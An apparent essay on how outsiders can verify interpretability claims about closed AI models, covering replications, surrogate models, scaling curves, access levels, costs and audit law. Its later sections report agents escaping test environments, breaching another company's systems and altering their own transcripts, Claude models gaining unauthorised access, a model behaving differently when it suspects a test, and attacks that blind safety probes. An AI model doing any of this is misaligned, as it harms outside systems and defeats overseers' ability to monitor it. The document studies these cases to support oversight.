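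Lek and colleagues instead rewarded descriptions based on the whole range of activations they fit. In Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this limited the growth of false claims during training while keeping the gains in usefulness. Some of the false claims therefore come from NLA training, and larger models could have the same problem. Denamganaï's measurements suggest why the usual reward barely corrects false details. Replacing a description with one from another activation increased the reconstruction error by about 24 degrees, while making one claim false increased it by only 0.06 degrees.

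Protocol differences are the easiest to miss. Bamdad's first attempt found no introspection in any Qwen2.5 model, including one in which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had reported an effect, and the controls all looked normal. But the injection strength came from an earlier study of how to steer a model while keeping its text coherent, and it was roughly 4 to 18 times weaker than Lindsey's. The injections changed the model's next-token probabilities barely more than random vectors did. The five successes appeared only after Bamdad raised the strength to match Lindsey's.

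A protocol can also suit one model better than another. When Macar and colleagues required a rigid answer format, detection fell in Gemma3-27B but not in Qwen3-235B. Someone who used only that prompt could easily mistake the difference for an effect of size. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* warns that swaps easily push smaller models too far, so identical settings don't guarantee an equivalent test.

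The SAE, workspace and superposition comparisons don't distinguish between the four explanations, because several things changed at once. Training SAEs of several sizes on both Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.1-70B, with one model writing all the labels, would separate the effect of model size from that of SAE size.

### Do matching outputs make a good stand-in?

Outsiders can't compare an open model's internals with a closed model's, but they can compare what the two models do. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta tested whether comparing behavior is enough to justify using an open model to explain a closed one. They compared eleven models, including Llama and Qwen models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Their main test used 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage.

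For each question x, they calculated the log-odds of the two answers:

ℓ(x) = log P("true") − log P("false")

Each log-probability equals the token's logit minus a constant that depends on all the other tokens. The constant cancels in the subtraction, so an outsider can recover the difference between two logits from the few token probabilities that some companies provide. The researchers then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change:

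Δℓ(x, i) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without sentence i)

If removing the third sentence lowers a model's log-odds from 4 to 1, that sentence contributed 3. Two models can both answer "true" while relying on different sentences.

The researchers measured agreement with r², the share of the variation in one model's values explained by a straight-line fit to another model's values. Between open and closed models, the median r² was 0.67 for the log-odds and 0.40 for the effects of removing sentences. Across all models, agreement on the effects of removal fell from 0.45 for sentences to 0.17 for single words.

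The gap between 0.67 and 0.40 partly reflects how the answers cluster. Two competent models give high log-odds when the answer is true and low ones when it's false, which produces a high r² even if their confidence is unrelated within each group. Among questions whose answer is "false", agreement was 0.41 for the log-odds and 0.43 for the effects. On questions that both models got right, they agreed more on the effects than on the log-odds. The study shows that matching answers can exaggerate how well one model stands in for another, but not that models generally agree more on answers than on reasons.

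Internal signals were even more misleading. The amount of attention each sentence received was very similar across the open models (median r² of 0.90), but one model's attention typically explained less than 1% of the variation in how another responded to removing sentences. Removing a sentence moved the final activations of different models by similar amounts (0.84), but how closely that movement lined up with the direction separating "true" from "false" was not very similar across models (0.20). However, attention is a weak measure of what a model uses, and Chlenski and colleagues didn't test activation patching or SAE features, which might transfer better.

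An outsider can tell from the open model Qwen 2.5-14B alone when its explanation is more likely to apply to GPT-4o. On the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen's most important sentence in the passage was also GPT-4o's in 82% of cases. Chance would give 29%, and choosing the sentence with the most words in common with the question gave 63%. On the other questions, Qwen's most important sentence matched GPT-4o's 47% of the time.

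This is a practical test for claims about which parts of a prompt matter. It can't establish that two models share a circuit, since different circuits can respond to the same sentence. Chlenski and colleagues also had to leave out Claude because it doesn't provide token probabilities, although five of the seven cases began with Claude.

### How much a replication should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out what a small-model result implies about a large model. Let H be the claim about the large model and E the result in the small one:

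P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The last fraction compares how likely the result would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. If the two probabilities are similar, the result should hardly change anyone's mind. The table uses made-up numbers for someone who starts out thinking the claim is 50% likely:

| Situation | Chance of success if the claim is true | Chance of success if it is false | Belief after a success | Belief after a null |
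|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effect should appear at every size | 80% | 5% | 94% | 17% |
| The effect should appear only at scale | 10% | 5% | 67% | 49% |
| An untrained network would usually pass too | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |

A null result is strong evidence in the first situation and almost no evidence in the second. In the third, a success provides little evidence because the test would probably have succeeded anyway. The random-network controls showed that this can happen with readable SAE features.

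If the claim is true, the chance of success is roughly the chance that the small model has the effect multiplied by the chance that the test would detect it. If 80% of small models had the effect but the injection was so weak that the test caught it only one time in eight, the product would again be 10%. Bamdad's first null result was probably due to a weak injection. A later null is more informative if the experimenter checks that the injection noticeably changes the model's output before looking for introspection.

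Ten independent null results in the second situation would lower the belief from 50% to about 37%. But if all ten models are too small for the same reason, the later results add almost no evidence beyond the first.

The weight of a null result also depends on the claim being tested. The Llama 405B study was meant to test whether introspection is a general property of large models with post-training. A sound null result on such a model would be strong evidence against that claim, but much weaker evidence against the claim that Opus 4.1 can introspect.

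### Whether large models are easier to read

How much weight to give a null result in a small model depends on whether clean structure should appear in small models at all. In a comment on *Thousand-dimensional structure* (Africa and Irving, 2026), a post about AI personas, Alex Spies suggests that clean structure often emerges more clearly in large models. Spies notes that the J-lens and NLAs seem to work much better on Claude than on Qwen 27B or even Llama 70B.

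The J-lens is the better example of the two because it takes little compute to fit, so a smaller compute budget probably doesn't explain the weaker results in Qwen. But Anthropic developed the lens and its tests on Claude, and may have settled on examples that suit Claude. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda also suspects that some of the finer properties reported for the workspace may not generalise between models.

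Comparing models within a family avoids some of these problems. The previous-token heads Trott studied became more specialised as Pythia models grew, and the rhyme became easier to decode at the newline as Gemma 3 models grew. But larger Pythia models also tended to use more components for the same task, and larger models in four families needed more neurons to predict each token. Individual parts may therefore be easier to label in larger models, but a complete explanation may also be longer.

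Some of the tidy geometry seen in small models may depend on their size. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* passes on a warning not to expect the toy model's pentagon, or the three-dimensional shapes that similar networks form, in GPT-4, which has far more dimensions. Features could still overlap in larger models.

The view that large models are cleaner makes a company's claims harder for outsiders to check. If size can explain every failed replication, no result in a small model counts against the claim. That explanation is more credible if the company said in advance how large a model must be to show the effect.

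### Predicting the next size

Another approach is to measure the effect at several sizes, fit a curve and predict the result for a larger model before testing it. A common form is

m(C) = e + A × C^(−β)

Here m is an error rate, C is the computing power used in training, and e is the level the error approaches with scale. A and β set how far above that level the error starts and how quickly it falls. Suppose a tool makes errors 40%, 25% and 17.5% of the time on three models, each trained with ten times as much computing power as the last. If e is 10%, the error above e halves each time, from 30 points to 15 to 7.5, so the curve predicts 13.75% for a fourth model. Because the curve has three adjustable numbers and fits the first three points exactly, only the fourth model's error rate can test it.

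Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) applies this approach to the company's own language models. These contain a module that represents the model's state as a sum of more than 33,000 labelled concepts, other concepts the model learns without labels, and a remainder. Guide Labs predicted four measures for a model with 8 billion parameters, including how accurately the module detects the labelled concepts, by fitting curves to results from much smaller models. Three measures were close to the predictions, and the fourth was better than predicted.

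Guide Labs also fitted the effects of model size and training data separately. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping the two kinds of concept apart, while more data brought the learned concepts closer to their human labels. Fits that separated size from data explained 62–94% of the variation, compared with 49–75% for fits that used computing power alone, though some of that improvement is automatic because the separated fits have more adjustable numbers.

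The 8-billion-parameter prediction is a real test, but an easier one than outsiders face with Claude. Guide Labs trains its models directly to detect the labelled concepts and to keep the two kinds of concept apart, so those measures should improve with scale much as ordinary prediction error does. Claude isn't trained to plan rhymes at the newline or to report injected vectors. Guide Labs also controlled the training recipe at every size, while outsiders have no small versions of Claude to measure.

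Abilities that appear suddenly are harder to predict. The two smallest Qwen3 models never chose "an" correctly, so a curve through their scores would have predicted continued failure. Measuring the probability of "an" instead of counting correct answers might have shown earlier progress. Even with six sizes, there may be no smooth trend to fit. In Bamdad's corrected experiment, the share of injection trials in which Qwen2.5 chat models reported a thought was:

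| Parameters | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a thought | 13% | 2% | 18% | 31% | 2% | 47% |

A smooth trend can also mislead researchers if they measure the wrong thing. In the poetry experiments, probe results improved with size even in the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, whose largest models hardly used the newline. To predict whether a larger model uses a mechanism, researchers need to track the effect of intervening on that mechanism at each size.

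## What independent verification requires

Anthropic's interpretability team long worked mainly toward a complete account of how neural networks compute. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that the team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Much of this work is "white-box" monitoring, which reads a model's activations instead of its text, and research into why models misbehave.

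One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what a model is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also sees a growing need to explain to the public why models misbehave, but such explanations may rest on activations that nobody outside the company can read.

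Evidence from inside a model can change how a safety test result is interpreted. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never misbehaved in 100 scenarios meant to tempt it, but in over 80% of them it said it suspected a test. When Anthropic's researchers steered it away from directions they associated with that suspicion, it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios under some settings, though most settings gave between 0 and 5%. Steering with random directions had no such effect, and even the highest rate was no worse than the previous model's, which was about 11%. Outsiders deciding how far to trust Sonnet 4.5 would want to know whether those numbers are right, but they have no way to rerun the experiment.

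### Levels of access

How much a check can settle depends mostly on what the checker can reach.

| What the checker has | What the check can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The paper and its published data | Whether the numbers are consistent and the controls support the conclusion | Whether the measurements are right |
| Released code and small open-weight models | Whether the method works elsewhere and passes known-answer and random-network tests | Whether a null result is due to size |
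| The largest open-weight models | Whether size and ordinary assistant training are enough to produce the effect | Whether the developer's own training matters |
| Agreed experiments on the closed model | Whether a particular result holds under controls that outsiders choose | Anything nobody thought to test |
| Full access for an auditor | Whether the result holds, and what else the auditor can find | Whether the public should believe the auditor |

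A careful reader can find real problems without running any experiments. For example, a reader can notice that Venkatesh's results table and text disagree about the smallest Qwen2.5 model, or that a grader's rare mistakes could inflate the NLA measure of evaluation awareness. But the reader still has to take the raw measurements on trust.

Small open-weight models are best for testing methods and less useful as stand-ins for closed models. Henry suggests a "sidecar" for closed models, which means running a smaller open-weight model on the same inputs and reading its activations, while accepting that they are only a proxy. The comparison by Chlenski and colleagues suggests that the proxy is fairly loose.

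The largest open-weight models remove much of the doubt about whether findings hold at larger sizes, but few people have studied the internals of models as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Cammarata's essay on readable neurons includes a graph from a model of that size. Henry points out that the essay calls the graph a hand-picked slice and says full audits at this scale haven't begun.

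For a claim about one closed model, the cheapest adequate check is probably an agreed experiment, run by the developer or by a host that both sides trust. It could work like this:

1. The outsider and the developer agree on the model, prompts, layers and strengths, and on what result would count against the claim. They publish this before anyone runs anything.
2. The outsider writes the code and debugs it on an open-weight model.
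3. The host runs the code unchanged on the closed model.
4. The host returns every reply and measurement, including those from control trials, and the outsider publishes the analysis without needing approval.

The outsider still has to trust that the host ran the right model. If the model has been released, the outsider can partly check this by sending the control prompts through the public interface and seeing whether the replies look similar. The outsider can also include a few injections so strong that the model ought to start talking about the concept. If it doesn't, something went wrong with the steering.

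Such an experiment can be small. For example, it could test whether Claude Opus 4.1 says yes more often when the concept in the question matches the injected one. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 20% from one of 10%, at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would need about 200 matching and 200 non-matching trials, each with a short reply. This would take little computing power, but only Anthropic can run this control at present, so outside researchers would need its permission.

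An agreed experiment can only test what it was designed to test, whereas an auditor with full access can follow up anything that looks odd. In 2025, Anthropic tested how much such access helps with a blind auditing game, separate from the NLA game described earlier. One group trained a model with a hidden objective, to please reward models, and four teams tried to discover it. The three teams that could study the model and its training data succeeded. The fourth team failed; it had only ordinary API access, so it could send prompts and read replies.

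The game doesn't show how much of the difference came from reading activations. Ordinary API access doesn't include training data either, and in a later comparison of techniques, searching the data was about as productive as using SAE features. An auditor with access to the weights but not the data might therefore miss something that a simple search of the data would find.

### Hardware and cost

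Independent verification requires at least enough memory to hold the model. A parameter normally takes two bytes, so a model with N billion parameters needs about 2N gigabytes for its parameters alone, and stored activations take more. Rounding each parameter to four bits cuts parameter memory to a quarter, but it may disturb the activations researchers want to study.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Minimum hardware at 16 bits |
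|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 5 GB | 1.3 GB | One 16 GB consumer card |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 14 GB | One 80 GB data-centre card |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 203 GB | Eight Nvidia H200s (1,128 GB together) |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Forty H200s |

One server with eight H200s can hold Llama 3.1 405B, with about 300 GB left for activations and tools. Kimi K3 doesn't fit even at four bits per weight.

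Transcoders also take up memory. A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model, so Hanna and colleagues designed circuit-tracer to leave part of them on disk until needed. They say the model itself has to fit on a single graphics processor. Even with that limit, the library was a big step, because earlier open-source work on feature circuits had stopped at models of about two billion parameters.

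Computing time varies more than memory. The J-lens for Qwen3.5-397B took about 8 processor-hours to fit. Reinforcement learning for the Gemma 3 27B NLA took 576 processor-hours, although the model is about 15 times smaller. If renting a processor cost $3 an hour, the lens would cost $24 and the NLA about $1,700. Failed runs and salaries would add a lot to both figures, but a university group could afford either.

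Cost therefore explains why outsiders seldom train new transcoders for very large models. They also rarely run cheap experiments, such as steering and patching, on models the size of Llama 3.1 405B, but there the obstacle is access to hardware rather than cost. Most groups don't have a server with eight data-centre processors, a problem that shared computing could solve.

### Shared tools and who controls them

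Neuronpedia already hosts fitted lenses and lets people trace circuits in a browser without writing code. Hanna and colleagues made circuit-tracer work with small models on Google Colab, which provides processors over the internet. The web address of a circuit traced with the library stores the annotated circuit, including which features the researcher grouped together, so a sceptic can open the same circuit and group the features differently.

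The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service with funding from the National Science Foundation, addresses the hardware problem by running large open-weight models on shared machines. Researchers send in code written with the NNSight library, which can read or change activations, and receive the results. In late 2025, Hanna and colleagues planned to connect circuit-tracer to NDIF. The service covers only open-weight models, but its design would suit closed ones because users never need a copy of the weights.

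Independent verification still depends heavily on the companies whose claims it tests. Independence has at least three parts: who pays, who writes the paper, and who chooses the experiments. A project can be independent in one of these ways but not the others.

Anthropic is closely involved in many of the tools. Its staff and fellows wrote circuit-tracer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supplied the NLAs that most outsiders have tested. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present another fellowship project, an improved J-lens called the J++ lens. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. Code, fitted lenses and a demonstration on Qwen 3.6 27B are public.

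Users can choose their own prompts, but they are still subject to the tools' limitations. For example, circuit-tracer's graphs take the model's attention pattern as given, so they often miss features that determine where a head attends. If every outside group uses the same library, all of them will miss the same things. A second implementation, such as EleutherAI's, helps because if the two gave different graphs for the same prompt and transcoders, at least one would have a bug, though agreement wouldn't test the transcoders themselves.

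The earlier replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, which was based on an advance draft of Anthropic's paper, failed to find intermediate results in arithmetic. Repeating the arithmetic test with the J++ lens would take few resources and is worthwhile because, in Ayonrinde and Lindsey's own tests, that lens found such intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens.

Invited reviews can still be fairly independent. Anthropic chose the reviewers, and they started from its list of experiments, but Nanda works for a competitor and reported that two of the tests had failed, and Dehaene and colleagues listed several ways in which the model differs from a brain. Lack of access was a bigger limit, because Nanda's team had to run its experiments on Qwen. Companies that sell interpretability tools, such as Goodfire, have different interests.

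Academic venues give outsiders the most freedom to choose. For 2026, BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* announced a special track on reproducibility and reliability at the workshop, which takes place alongside a large language-processing conference in Budapest. The accompanying BlackboxNLP Reproducibility Challenge asked participants to pick published work and test it in ways such as these:

- comparing it with stronger baselines, including random and trivial ones;
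- removing parts of a method to see which ones produce the result;
- trying other models, tasks or software, for instance through NDIF;
- measuring success differently, including whether people find the method useful.

The challenge explicitly welcomed negative results, which are often hard to publish. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, will try out the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, until now a separate event, as an official track in 2026, according to its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. These venues reward researchers for checking claims but can't provide access to Claude.

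### What a paper has to report

Many of the failed replications were hard to interpret because the original paper or the replication lacked something that would have been easy to include.

| Detail | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer, position and strength of each intervention | A weak intervention can look like a missing mechanism | Bamdad's first null result on introspection |
| Probabilities before and after | A large ratio can hide a tiny effect | A 33,860-fold rise left one rhyme word below 1% |
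| All prompts tried, including failures | Selected examples don't show how often a method works | Attribution graphs gave insight on about a quarter of prompts |
| Random controls | Some results appear even when there is nothing to find | SAE features from a randomised Pythia model were easy to describe |
| The best simple alternative | A tool may work and still not be worth using | A linear probe beat SAE features at detecting harmful requests |
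| A prediction for other sizes | It settles in advance whether a null result counts | Guide Labs predicted four measures for its largest model |

Even a published strength may not transfer, because models differ in how long their activation vectors are. A more portable number is the length of the added vector relative to the activation it changes:

r = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

The ratio r = α‖v‖/‖h‖ measures steering strength relative to the residual stream, where v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and ‖h‖ is the typical length of the residual stream vector at the steered layer. A vector of length 10 at strength 4 gives r = 0.4 in a model whose residual stream has length 100, but r = 2 in one where it has length 20. Using the same α in both models would therefore steer the second five times as hard. Matching r is a better starting point than copying α, though it doesn't guarantee the same effect,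 since some directions matter more than others.

Papers probably omit failed prompts more easily than any other detail. Suppose a method gives a striking result by chance on 5% of prompts. A team that tries 200 prompts will have about ten striking examples, enough to fill a paper, and a reader who sees only those ten can't tell that the method failed on the other 190. A list of every prompt tried, with one line on each outcome, would be enough to show the failure rate.

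Sharkey and colleagues treat validation as a separate step, after researchers have divided a network into parts and described what the parts do. They define understanding a network's decisions partly as being able to predict its behaviour on arbitrary inputs. Companies with closed models could therefore publish, with each mechanism they report, a prediction about the model's outputs that anyone can test through the public interface. Wang and colleagues did something like this with GPT-2 small when they used its circuit to predict that repeating both names would cause errors. A correct prediction wouldn't prove the mechanism, because another mechanism might produce the same error, but an incorrect one would count against it.

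A prediction for smaller models also has to be specific enough for results to contradict it. "Larger models should show this more clearly" rules out very little. A more specific prediction would be that models above 30 billion parameters should change the rhyme in at least a third of trials when researchers patch the newline. The results for Qwen3-32B would have contradicted that prediction.

### Outside auditors and legal powers

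Outsiders have recently gained more access to AI companies, though mostly to their records. In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Henry, their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and a message board the agents had used.

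This was a weak basis for judging what the agents were doing. They had looked into ways of altering their own transcripts, and METR found successful small alterations in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. Reading the activations might not have revealed what the agents were doing, though. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in late 2025 that most existing techniques work poorly on large models acting over many steps in complex environments.

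Anthropic's experience suggests that outside review can help before the reviewer has started. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but this search missed some of the relevant files. Staff found the fourth case while preparing transcripts for METR to review. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

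Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's access grew in October, and that its researchers can now use Anthropic's internal systems for safety reviews much as employees do. If this includes the interpretability team's tools, METR could rerun the introspection or workspace experiments on Claude itself. But employee-level access may not include those tools, because most employees of an AI company don't need to edit a model's activations.

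The White House accord of September 2026 will bring in more auditors. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have each agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for completing the audits. None of the dated commitments mentions weights or activations.

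Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real. The scope matters most for interpretability. Auditors must assess whether a company's safety controls work. If one of those controls is a monitor that reads activations, of the kind Anthropic's team is now developing, an auditor can't assess it properly from documents and would have to run it on known cases, including some the developer hasn't seen.

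The European Union has stronger powers. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses access. The article doesn't mention weights or activations, but its wording seems broad enough to cover a steering experiment on the provider's own machines.

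The Commission can order an evaluation only to check compliance when other information isn't enough, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. Doubts about a paper on rhyming wouldn't be enough to demand access. A safety claim that depended on reading a model's internals would give it a stronger reason. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which could exclude an unreleased model like the one METR couldn't query. Because the Commission must protect trade secrets, other researchers might see its conclusion without the data behind it.

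### Reasons for restricting access

The main arguments for keeping weights closed concern theft, misuse and competition. Theft is a serious worry because every organisation with a copy of the weights is another target. METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. The risk of theft is a good argument against sending weights to auditors, but a much weaker one against letting auditors run experiments where the weights already are.

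Misuse is harder to deal with, because the ability to edit activations is a risk. Macar and colleagues removed the direction for refusal from Gemma to study introspection, but the same edit to a frontier model could make it help with a cyberattack. A host can reduce this risk by approving experiments one at a time and returning measurements instead of free text. This makes verification less independent, because whoever approves the experiments can also block those that might produce unwelcome results. One remedy would be to let the developer refuse only for reasons listed in advance, and to publish each refusal.

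Developers also have reason to keep the details of a deployed monitor secret. Henry cites experiments by Bailey and colleagues that reduced a probe's detection rate to zero. The attackers needed access to the probe or control over training, so publishing a working probe could help people evade it. But a company can publish how it builds and tests its probes without releasing the ones it uses, and an auditor can test those in private.

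Competition is the reason for withholding access that outsiders find hardest to judge. Activations from a current model could help a rival copy it, and weights may reveal how the company trained it. Both concerns fade as a model ages. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the subjects of the SAE and poetry papers, both date from 2024, and open-weight models have since overtaken them. Anthropic could place both Claude models with a trusted host at little commercial risk, together with the SAEs and the cross-layer transcoder from the original papers. Outsiders could then redo the Texas swap on the model Lindsey and colleagues used. They would need only Haiku itself to patch the newline in the rabbit couplet.
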